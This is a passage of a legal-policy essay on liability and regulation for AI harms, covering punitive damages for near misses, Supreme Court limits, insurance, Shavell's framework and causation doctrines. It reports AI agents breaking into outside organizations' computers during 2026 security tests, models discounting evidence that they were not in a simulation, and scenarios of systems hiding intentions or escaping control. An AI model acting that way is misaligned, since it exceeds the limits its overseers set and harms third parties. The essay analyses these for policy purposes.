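During security tests in 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside organizations' computers. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and it later judged that they had discounted evidence that they were not. These incidents are close to the cases Weil had in mind, because a system went past the limits people had set for it and did modest damage.

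The organizations whose computers the agents entered could sue, mainly for the cost of investigating the intrusion, repairing the systems and replacing passwords, plus any business lost in the meantime. Their customers could perhaps sue too if private data leaked. But existing law makes these claims difficult. Product liability fits badly because the developers were using their own models, not selling them. In negligence cases, courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue, but it mostly covers intentional or knowing access and rules out suits over negligently designed software.

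Ramakrishnan would change negligence law to deal with cases like these. He thinks that when a model does something that would be a serious wrong or a crime if a person did it, courts should compensate financial losses too, and let the jury decide the case without further proof that the developer was careless. A break-in by an agent seems to qualify as both a serious wrong and a crime.

Weil's formula requires a hacking victim to sue for its losses, and California's suit against OpenAI isn't such a claim. A victim may also decide not to sue because its loss is modest, it does business with the developer, or it is embarrassed about its own security.

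Suppose one sued anyway under Weil's rules and proved a $2 million loss. The court would first need an estimate of N, the uninsurable harm that a reasonable developer would have expected when it ran the test. Weil suggests that specialists list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that the system would do it if capable. If both are 1%, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000. The total for the listed ways is a minimum, since nobody can list them all. The specialists may use the incident to decide which ways to examine, but must not raise their estimates because of it, since the developer didn't know about it when deciding to go ahead.

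The court would then have to decide how closely the break-in was connected to a possible catastrophe, and the two sides could explain the same facts very differently. The developer would blame a badly configured test environment. Fixing that would prevent another break-in without changing the model, but it would do little about the larger danger, so the elasticity would be low. If the cause was instead the model's tendency to continue when it should have stopped, as the victim would argue, training that out would reduce both risks and the elasticity would be high. Anthropic's finding about discounted evidence supports the victim's explanation.

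Finally, the court would have to estimate how many such suits the developer should have expected. If the estimate were 50 suits for $10 million each, instead of 0.5, the $1 billion in the earlier example would come to only $20 million per suit, twice the compensation. The scheme is easier to run, and to defend under the Constitution, when break-ins are frequent.

### The Supreme Court's limits

The Supreme Court treats very large punitive awards as a violation of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer that had mishandled a claim faced $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The Court overturned the punitive award and said that few awards beyond a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. Under that guideline, a court could award perhaps $90 million in punitive damages for a $10 million harm, less than a twentieth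 of the amount needed in the example.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a bigger obstacle. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't part of the case, although it may consider those injuries when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court also explained that the potential harm it had previously allowed juries to consider was potential harm to the claimant. Almost all of the $2 billion in the example is for potential harm to other people.

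Some cases favor Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the US Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, more than 500 times the actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. In an example the lead opinion borrowed from a state court, a man fires a gun into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, and a jury could reasonably make him pay thousands. Even the *Philip Morris* award survived, after Oregon's supreme court upheld it again on other grounds and the US Supreme Court dismissed the company's last appeal.

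State law also requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Weil thinks this requirement makes no sense if the purpose is deterrence, but he doesn't expect judges to drop it, since they didn't follow Polinsky and Shavell's similar argument. He is more hopeful about legislation, which could remove the requirement and give companies clear warning of what they might owe. That warning would partly answer the concern in *State Farm* about fairness to defendants who couldn't have foreseen the penalty. It would do less to address *Philip Morris*, because the other people put at risk still wouldn't be parties to the case. Legislators might get around that ruling by making the extra sum a civil penalty owed to the state. Weil already suggests paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. But a penalty that only officials could seek would lose much of the advantage of private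 suits.

Wrongful-death law would need amending too. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, and the estate can sue for what the person suffered beforehand, but nobody can recover the value of the life to the person who lost it. If courts applied these rules literally, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. Weil doubts that a court that accepted the rest of his argument would apply them so literally. He would still like wrongful-death statutes to count the value of life, perhaps at the roughly $10 million that federal agencies use.

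### Disagreement about the risk

Experts differ enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the award is proportional to the chance they estimate. In the example, an expert who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would recommend $2 billion, while one who put it at 1 in 10 million would recommend $2 million.

Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury makes its estimate after a system has failed in a revealing way, while a regulator has to guess beforehand. He also thinks juries needn't be accurate in each case, because a developer decides how careful to be before any trial, based on the award it expects, and awards that are too high will tend to offset those that are too low.

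The first reply seems only partly right. A regulator can require a developer to seal off the computers on which it tests its agents without putting a dollar value on the end of civilization, but a jury applying Weil's formula has to set one. The second reply holds only if there is no consistent bias, which is hard to check. Filan suggested that ten near-miss cases would be much better than one, because developers could learn roughly what juries do. Weil agreed that more cases would help, but said that in principle developers only need to expect them. If that expectation made developers careful enough, there might never be a trial.

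Filan also raised the problem of executives who sincerely believe that their model can't cause a catastrophe, and so see no reason to pay to prevent one. Their company might still worry that a jury would disagree. Weil would also require the company to buy insurance, so that a more cautious insurer had to approve the risk.

### Catastrophes without warning

Weil concedes that his scheme fails if catastrophes are likely to happen without any near misses. *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that with 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum that a developer could insure. With only ten, they probably can't give developers enough reason to prevent the most extreme risks. Weil told Filan that insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion, so punitive damages could deal with a $10 trillion disaster if there were 1,000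 near misses per catastrophe, and a $100 billion disaster if there were ten.

By the same calculation, the scheme works badly for extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. If no award can exceed $10 billion, covering that loss would take eight million successful near-miss suits for every extinction. Weil assumes a much higher insurable limit of $1 trillion, which would still require 80,000 suits. The scheme looks far more promising for a disaster that costs a few trillion dollars.

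Nobody knows how many near misses to expect. Weil thinks that some misaligned systems will be too short-sighted to hide what they are doing, and that others will try to escape human control and fail, harming a few people. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence for this view, but we can learn little from them about a system capable enough to hide its intentions until it could succeed, which is the case that worries Filan. Weil answers that a similar but slightly weaker system would probably have failed first. He adds that if near misses turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do drugs.

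Large awards might also lead a developer to work hard to eliminate the small incidents that serve as warnings, while leaving the larger danger as it was. In theory, Weil's formula removes the reward for this. If the developer in the example cut the expected number of near-miss suits from 0.5 to 0.05 without changing the risk of catastrophe, each award would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion, and its expected bill would still be $1 billion. In practice, the developer would gain if the larger award exceeded what it could pay. It would also gain under Weil's shortcut, in which the jury counts only the harm actually done, an estimate Weil thinks juries will find easy. Its expected bill would then fall from $500 million to $50 million, so it would profit if suppressing the incidents cost less than that saving.

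Ramakrishnan describes a related problem with liability in general. A developer that investigates the dangers of its own models creates evidence that can be used against it in court, so the threat of lawsuits discourages it from looking for dangers and from telling anyone what it finds. This matters because society relies heavily on developers to discover these dangers. Weil partly anticipates the problem by basing N on what the developer knew or reasonably should have known, so a danger the developer didn't know about still counts if proper testing would have revealed it. The court would then have to work out what the developer would have found if it had run those tests.

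### What strict liability would discourage

Ramakrishnan's main objection to a general rule of strict liability is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer would have to pay for the theft, though it earned almost nothing from the skills that honest beginners gained. Similarly, a model might answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse far more often than is good for its users.

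Weil answers that governments should subsidize AI that benefits the public and let developers pay for the damage. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change the developer's decision about the medicine, because the developer still saves on lawsuits by refusing, however much money it receives. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for everyday uses. The case for strict liability is stronger if it covers only exceptionally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, but then someone has to decide which abilities count. An autonomous attack on a power grid presumably would and finding flaws in simple code would not, but much useful security work lies between the two.

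Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability works worse than negligence when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In his example a company worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion disaster, and can choose among three levels of safety. The costs below follow from his figures:

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected cost if always liable | Expected cost if a court would excuse it |
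|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

The company can never lose more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability the basic regime is cheapest for it. Under a negligence rule, if a court would find the company negligent with the basic regime but not with the advanced one, the company does better to spend $50 million on the advanced regime. Ramakrishnan says negligence also gives the company a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive regime, but no company would spend $200 million to escape an expected cost of $60 million. Society needs the comprehensive regime, though, because moving up to it from the advanced regime costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. Near-miss awards could supply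 the missing incentive under either rule, provided that each award stayed below the company's $5 billion.

Critics worry particularly about applying strict liability to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can't monitor how people use such a model, restore safeguards that they remove, or recall it. Yet it could owe damages for years for the acts of strangers, often without having earned anything from them. Some in the industry, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, want liability to apply only to specific applications, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan considers that indefensible, but he warns that strict liability would take no account of the benefits of open release. Open release lets independent researchers study the models, reduces a few large companies' control over the market, and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. Weil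 accepts that a developer could be liable for harm done with a modified version of its open model. If the danger is as great as he fears, discouraging some of these releases is part of the purpose of strict liability.

### Bills that would widen liability

Several proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous defects. Claimants would still have to prove a defect in most cases, so liability under the bill would be much less strict than it is for using dynamite.

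*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded to the break-ins of 2026 with a bill to make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in criminal as well as civil cases. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, supporters argued that this would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability could also put managers at risk of prison, which damages can't do, though prosecutors would have to decide whose state of mind counts when no person intended the attack.

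In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue a developer they have no contract with (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the proposal as draft legislation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care is a negligence standard, so the Senate draft would be a milder change than strict liability. It would also override state AI laws, which could leave victims worse off if those included laws that help them sue.

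The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has gone furthest by offering legislators a model bill that would make developers of frontier models strictly liable while leaving negligence and product liability claims in place. Victims could sue individually or as a class for up to six years after discovering an injury, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. Developers couldn't force victims into private arbitration or rely on waivers. The bill would also void contracts that make someone else cover a frontier developer's losses, so a developer of open-weight models couldn't use its license to pass those losses on to the people who download the models.

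These provisions mostly follow the first half of Weil's proposal, strict liability. None would impose punitive damages for near misses, and without those damages, even strictly liable developers would not pay for the largest risks they create.

Opponents object even to the first half of the proposal. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, argued in 2025 for a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, partly because differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. Weil replied in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that a moratorium risked leaving a regulatory vacuum. But he acknowledged to Filan that legislators almost never make it easier to sue, and that "tort reform" nearly always means making it harder. He hopes AI will be an exception because paying for the harm one causes looks moderate compared with alternatives such as moratoriums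 and bans on AI.

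## The view that regulation must lead because liability and insurance fall short

A regulator can order a precaution before anyone is hurt, and the order binds a company whether or not it could pay for the harm. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) is the usual starting point for deciding when this is better than waiting for lawsuits. It compares regulation with liability by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Shavell was writing about accidents and pollution, but the same questions apply fairly easily to AI.

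### Shavell's four tests

Companies usually know their own circumstances better than officials do, which is the main argument for liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), a companion paper, gives the example of someone cutting down a tree in a backyard. No agency could know the chance of that tree hitting that neighbor's garage. An agency without such knowledge has to write one rule for everybody. If it required every frontier developer to buy the $50 million monitoring from the earlier example, a developer with a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident would prevent $100 million of expected harm. A developer whose model was a tenth as dangerous would spend the same money to prevent $10 million. One whose model was five times as dangerous could do no more than the rule required, though it ought to do much more.

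Sometimes a regulator knows more about a danger than companies do, as it may about diseases that take an epidemiologist to detect. Knowledge about AI risks seems to be split between the two. Developers know how they trained a model and how it behaved in internal tests, while governments probably know more about which steps in making a pathogen are hard. A regulator that received incident reports from every developer would also learn things that no single developer knew. Shavell shows that a rule is especially useful when companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands.

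An AI catastrophe could cause losses greater than everything the responsible company owns, as could the dam collapses and nuclear accidents that Shavell gives as reasons to regulate. Companies can also escape suit when nobody can trace the harm, when it appears years later, or when it is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worthwhile to sue. Shavell mentions lung cancer, which might come from a workplace, from medical X-rays or from neither. Investigators could find it similarly hard to trace a terrorist attack to a chatbot that helped the attacker.

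Liability is cheaper to enforce than regulation because courts examine a defendant's care only after an accident, while officials ordinarily check compliance whether or not any harm occurs (Shavell 2012, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*). If the yearly chance of an accident is 2%, annual inspections would average 50 for every trial. That is a serious expense when there are millions of drivers to inspect, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If inspecting one of them cost $5 million a year, the inspections would pay for themselves by lowering the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1.95%.

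For catastrophic AI risk, then, the developer's inability to pay and its chance of escaping suit are strong reasons to regulate. The developer's better knowledge is a reason for caution about the rules. Running costs hardly matter. Shavell thought American practice roughly followed his tests, with liability governing everyday accidents and regulation governing large hazards to health and the environment. He added that interest groups also influence the choice.

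### Why insurers might not reward safety

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University's Fletcher School, reach a similar conclusion by looking at insurers. They argue that companies facing more liability will buy more insurance, so stricter liability gives insurers much of the power to decide which safeguards are worth having.

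To reward a careful developer, an insurer has to know how often each type of accident happens, how well the developer has protected itself, and which precautions work. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may manage this for crashes of self-driving cars, which are public and fairly frequent. They doubt it for most risks from chatbots and agents. Companies don't have to report most incidents, the systems change too fast for last year's losses to predict next year's well, and specialists don't agree on what makes a model safe. An insurer that investigated its customers thoroughly might also lose them to a rival that only sent a questionnaire. It would therefore set premiums mainly by revenue and industry, as Schwarcz and Wolff say most cyber insurers do, and the developer would get no discount for the $50 million monitoring.

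Insurers would still want to pay fewer claims, but they can do that without preventing accidents. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect insurers to bring in lawyers early to keep investigators' findings out of court, or to ask for symbolic safeguards that help mainly in litigation.

Schwarcz and Wolff would instead have governments require companies to report harms and carry out audits and tests. They approve of California's decision to focus on transparency in SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that relied more on liability. They also warn against waiting. A 2002 California law made companies disclose breaches of personal data, but Congress didn't pass a law requiring reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay on officials who assumed that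 insurers and other private companies would collect the data.

Schwarcz and Wolff's argument works best for companies that insure most of their liability. A large AI developer may have to bear much of a big loss itself, as Anthropic did with at least part of its copyright settlement, and a badly set premium doesn't weaken its incentive to avoid losses that its insurer won't pay. For such a developer, the bigger problem is probably that it can't pay more than it owns. Reporting alone wouldn't make a developer buy a $50 million precaution either, and Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. Better data would also help insurers set premiums, so their proposal could make liability work better as well as replace it. Trout, who works for a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, replied in a post for the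 Institute for Law & AI that the effect on safety will depend on how the young market for AI insurance matures.

### Safety research and the race between developers

Even Weil, who wants liability to be the centerpiece of AI policy, thinks it leaves two problems unsolved. One, described in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024), is that safety research is a public good: any number of developers can use the same idea, and its discoverer can't easily stop them. If a better method of detecting deception in models cost $150 million to develop, and reduced expected liability by $100 million for its developer and $60 million for each of three rivals, the total benefit would be $280 million. The developer would still lose $50 million by doing the research.

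Weil suggests funding research through prizes, other public subsidies and philanthropy. Ordinary safety regulation wouldn't help much, because an agency can require developers to use a known method but can hardly order them to discover a new one. The need for this research is therefore a better argument for public money than for regulation.

The other problem Weil raises is that one developer's speed puts pressure on the rest. He imagines that Meta releases the weights of a model and Chinese laboratories learn enough from it to approach the frontier. OpenAI, feeling threatened, rushes out a system that causes harm. A court might hold OpenAI liable, but Meta's connection to the harm is too remote to support a claim against Meta.

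Making AI developers pay for all the harm they cause might not stop them from racing to release models. Suppose releasing a model three months early would win a developer $300 million of business, nearly all of it from a rival, but add $200 million of expected harm. Even if the developer were certain to pay for all the harm, it would come out $100 million ahead by releasing early. Society would be almost $200 million worse off, because nearly all the business would only have moved from one company to another. If the rival also released early, both might keep the customers they started with but sell more dangerous products.

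If a rule made both developers wait, neither would lose customers, so racing is a much stronger argument for regulation than the research problem is. But an American rule wouldn't bind a Chinese competitor. Weil suggests that international coordination and antitrust exemptions, which Amodei also asked for, might slow the race, and that open-weight releases may warrant some direct regulation.

### The case against relying on regulators

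Weil's main argument against relying on regulators, which he also uses to defend juries, is that officials have to estimate the danger before anything has gone wrong. Weil adds that to set a sensible rule, they also have to judge from outside the company how far it would reduce the danger, what it would cost developers, and how much useful innovation it would prevent. A developer that expects to pay for harm can act on everything it knows about its own model. When it discovers a new danger, it can change its precautions that day without first persuading an agency.

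Weil expects even capable officials to make some rules too strict and others too lax. He thinks the rules most clearly worth having would require precautions that developers would very likely take anyway if they expected to pay for the harm. His example of excessive strictness is nuclear power, where he says safety rules, strengthened after a 1974 law, almost entirely stifled an energy source that has proved much safer than coal. Nuclear regulators had an easier job because engineers know how to make a power plant safe. Nobody knows how to do that for AI systems of unlimited capability, so Weil thinks no set of rules could ensure safety except a ban on models above some level of capability. Strict liability would at least give developers a reason to keep looking for better methods, which a rule doesn't do once they have satisfied it.

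Agencies can also be slow, or captured, meaning they serve the industry they oversee. AI companies are rich and employ many of the people who understand the most capable models, so an agency would depend on them for much of its information. Some legislators hope to avoid this problem by licensing private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors and have them report to federal officials. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that developers would typically choose and pay the auditors, much as issuers of securities shopped for lenient credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could withdraw a lenient auditor's license, but to detect the leniency it would need the same expertise and independence that private auditors were meant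 to supply.

These are good reasons to expect some bad rules. But the developer's superior knowledge protects the public only if the developer gains by acting on it, and a company gains little by preventing a disaster whose damages would far exceed what it could pay. Courts are also slow, which is why Weil wants legislators to write the new liability rules in advance. By July 2026 he had also accepted that insurance premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks, and called for "targeted public oversight" of those risks. So he and the supporters of regulation now disagree mainly about harms that a developer and its insurers could pay for.

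### Combining liability with safety rules

American law commonly uses both systems at once. A drug company has to test a new drug before the government will license it, and patients can still sue if the drug injures them. Shavell's companion paper explains why this can work better than either system alone. In his numerical example, each company would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident, with every amount equally common. Each knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only how the figures are distributed. If there were no liability, the best rule would make every company spend $86 on care. The best rule alongside liability depends on how much the companies own and how often victims sue:

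| Company's assets | Chance of being sued after an accident | Better system if used alone | Best required spending alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86 |

If companies have $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the regulator can lower the required spending to $70, because fear of lawsuits makes most companies spend more than that anyway. The rule then affects only companies that would do less than about $13,000 of harm. If companies have $60,000 of assets and a 50% chance of being sued, liability is too weak to make any of them spend more than the $86 the rule requires, so adding liability to regulation achieves nothing.

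Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, find a different reason to combine liability with regulation, which applies even when companies can pay and victims always sue. Under negligence, a company has to guess how much care a court will demand, and for a new technology (they mention genetic engineering) the guess may be very uncertain. Take the developer with $200 million of yearly expected harm, which the monitoring would halve. If it thinks a court would find it negligent 40% of the time without the monitoring and 35% with it, the monitoring lowers its expected payments from $80 million to $35 million. That saves $45 million, but the monitoring costs $50 million, so the developer won't do it. When a company is only slightly unsure, it may do the opposite and take too much care, because a little extra makes it much less likely to be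 found negligent.

When a company is very uncertain what standard of care a court will apply, a minimum safety rule pushes it to take more care by ruling out the lowest standards the court might have accepted. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that the rule should usually require less than the ideal level of care, since the threat of a lawsuit will make up the difference. If companies are already too careful, the rule makes matters worse.

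AI resembles their uncertain case because there are few settled norms for testing or releasing an AI model. But their analysis leaves out bankruptcy, so the advice to set a modest rule fits an AI agent deleting a customer's files better than it fits an engineered pandemic. Shavell's last row is a closer match for a disaster that costs far more than the developer could pay, and in that case the regulator should set the rule as if nobody could sue.

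### Whether obeying the rules should excuse a developer

Safety rules can help claimants. In many American courts, breaking a safety statute meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred counts as negligence in itself, so a victim would not have to prove what a reasonable AI developer does. Complying with safety rules generally doesn't protect a developer from liability, although a jury may take it into account. Kolstad and colleagues wrote in 1987 that no court accepted compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defense to negligence.

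In Shavell's example, where companies have $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of being sued if they cause harm, the most dangerous companies spend about $89 on care, although the rule requires only $70. If obeying the rule excused them from liability, they would all spend $70. A regulator who excused them would have to raise the requirement back to $86, which is too much for the safer companies and too little for the most dangerous ones.

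Regulatory compliance makes more sense as an excuse from liability when an agency has examined the particular product closely, or when mistaken verdicts might drive something valuable, such as a vaccine, off the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law barred state-law claims over a heart catheter that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved after detailed review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a musician who had lost part of her arm to recover from a drug's maker, even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. The Court relied partly on the wording of the statutes, so Congress could choose either result for AI.

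State legislators have already tried to give AI developers some legal protection for meeting outside standards. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have shielded developers from tort claims if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state. Weil argues that such a shield gives developers an incentive to do whatever earns the shield, rather than to reduce risk by any worthwhile means. Connecticut chose a milder pilot program, in which certification by an approved auditor will help a company in court but not fully protect it.

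An excuse based on SB 53 would be harder to defend than either, because a developer that only had to follow its own published framework would write the standard that excused it.

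## Which catastrophic harms could anyone sue over?

Even if no safety rule excuses a developer, it pays nothing in negligence unless a victim can prove duty, breach, causation and loss. Strict liability removes only the need to prove breach.

A RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), asked 24 American experts how law and policy could make an AI catastrophe less likely. It names cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control among the dangers. Four invented cases show where claims over such disasters would fail:

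- Pandemic: a group releases an engineered virus that kills a million people, after a chatbot helped with one of the many steps.
- Grid attack: an AI agent cuts off a region's electricity for a week. Its unknown operator built it on an open-weight model from a Chinese developer.
- Bad advice: for ten years, a popular assistant steers savers toward slightly worse investments, which costs 50 million people $40 a year each.
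- Final catastrophe: a system that has escaped human control kills everyone, or leaves too little of society for courts to function.

### Crimes by other people

In the pandemic and the grid attack, a criminal, rather than the developer, directly harms the victims. Courts once tended to hold that a deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. Many now hold a defendant liable if its conduct was careless because of the risk of that very crime.

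The closest precedent for the pandemic is *United States v. Stevens* (Anstead, 2008), a ruling by Florida's Supreme Court. Robert Stevens died in 2001 after someone mailed anthrax to his workplace. His widow sued the federal government and a private laboratory, alleging that the anthrax came from one of them and that samples had been missing from an army laboratory since 1992. The defendants argued that they had no duty to protect a stranger from an unknown person's crime, but the court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public reasonable care to keep it from thieves, and that the duty grows with the risk. Anstead added that a claimant who establishes a duty may still fail to prove causation. The case never reached that question because the government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million.

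Ramakrishnan cites *Stevens* to support a duty to stop thieves from copying a dangerous model's weights. It is less clear that the case covers a chatbot's answers. In *Herndon v. Shands Teaching Hospital and Clinics, Inc*, a Florida appeals court let a claim proceed over drugs that a hospital worker had allegedly taken and used to kill someone. A dissenting judge objected that anthrax can kill anyone who touches it, while the drugs were harmful only if injected. Another Florida court refused to extend *Stevens* to a stolen car. In a passage quoted by Florida Legal Blog (2010), the judges said that the defendant must have created or controlled the risk, and that foreseeability alone is not enough. Instructions for growing a virus are more like the drugs than the anthrax, since they harm nobody until someone acts on them.

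Courts are also wary of holding sellers responsible for their customers' crimes. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gunmakers owed no duty to the victims of illegally obtained handguns, partly because the makers were too remote from the criminals. A developer that publishes its model's weights is in much the same position as the gunmakers, but one that hosts its own model is less remote, because it supplies every answer itself and can watch for dangerous requests.

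The developer might also blame the user for jailbreaking the model (defeating its safeguards). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that the developer would have to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that the safeguards were adequate. If nobody identifies the attackers, both this defense and the victims' claim may fail for lack of evidence.

A court can reject victims' claims partly because a disaster harmed so many people. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a 77-year-old man sued after falling on unlit stairs during New York's 1977 blackout. Earlier litigation had established that the electricity company was grossly negligent. He was its customer for his apartment, but his landlord paid for the lighting on the stairs, so the state's highest court held that the company owed him no duty there. The judges said they wanted to limit liability because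 millions of people had lost power. A court hearing claims over the grid attack might well rule the same way.

### What the developer should have foreseen

Negligence law usually doesn't cover harm that nobody could have foreseen, so both sides will argue over how to describe the harm. Abungu (2026) points out in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that claimants will describe the risk broadly, while developers will point to the strange chain of events that led to the injury. He is most concerned about states where judges consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, because they can then dismiss a case before a jury hears it. He wants those judges to accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. He argues that developers chose to build systems whose behavior is hard to predict, and that this choice shouldn't let them escape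 liability.

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that existing law already allows a broad description of the harm, because the *Restatement* leaves the level of generality to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts. California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. But a broad description settles only whether somebody owed a duty. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that such a description does not help a court divide fault between a developer and a user when neither could predict what the agent would do.

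Developers will probably find it harder to argue that a harm was unforeseeable when it is a well-known catastrophic risk than when nobody had described that type of harm. A developer that publishes a plan for preventing its models from helping to make biological weapons, for example, can hardly say later that the possibility had not occurred to it.

### Whether the model made a difference

Claimants must show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not merely that its model did. Weil considers this a serious weakness of negligence law, because claimants may have to identify an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If the developer skipped a round of testing, claimants must show that the tests would have found the problem and led to a fix.

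Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal illness after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. By the same reasoning, if a developer carelessly left out a filter against virology questions and terrorists then got virology help from its model, the victims could probably get their case to a jury.

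Without such leniency, the pandemic claim must meet the ordinary civil standard of proof, which requires showing that the chatbot more likely than not made the difference. Suppose the group would have had a 10% chance of making the virus without the chatbot and a 15% chance with it. If the group succeeds, the probability that the chatbot made the difference is (15 − 10) / 15, or one in three, so the claim fails. The developer would owe nothing unless the chatbot more than doubled the group's chance of success, in which case the developer would owe full damages. If the chatbot gave the same help to many such groups, its developer would be responsible for a third of the successful attacks but would not have to pay for any of them.

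More models make the problem worse. The group may have consulted three chatbots, or the developer may argue that a rival's model would have given the same answer. That argument becomes more plausible as competitors catch up. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), where two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit a companion in the eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove that the pellet wasn't his. The comparison is much weaker if only one of three developers was careless, or if one can't be brought to court, because both hunters had been careless and both were in court.

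### The DES cases

Courts have made companies pay for harm that could not be traced to any one of them, most boldly in litigation over DES, a drug that American doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage until 1971. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later, when they could no longer tell which of about 200 companies had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay a share of the award equal to its market share, unless it proved it could not have made the pills in question. Over many cases, a company's payments should come close to the harm its own pills did. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court went further and made companies pay their share even if they could prove a particular claimant's pills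 were not theirs.

Lior would extend market-share liability to AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models resemble one another, and some harms may appear only years later. She acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply the doctrine to anything but DES. In *Hamilton*, for example, the judges also rejected market-share liability for guns, because guns are not identical and makers sell them in different ways.

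AI models differ in how well they are safeguarded, and dividing liability by market share ignores this. If a developer with 60% of users had excellent safeguards and one with 2% had none, the careful developer would still pay thirty times as much. The rule also weakens the incentive to take care. If every developer pays a fixed share of the whole industry's harm, one with 2% of the market saves only $2 million by preventing $100 million of harm.

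A court could instead divide the damages according to how dangerous each model was. Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a similar approach in its own DES case, *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), by letting juries consider each company's conduct as well as its sales. For AI, a jury might compare how much each model helped novices in laboratory tests. This would work reasonably well if investigators knew that the attackers had used a chatbot but not which one. The DES daughters knew what drug their mothers had taken, whereas victims of a pandemic might never learn whether AI was involved.

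### Open weights from abroad

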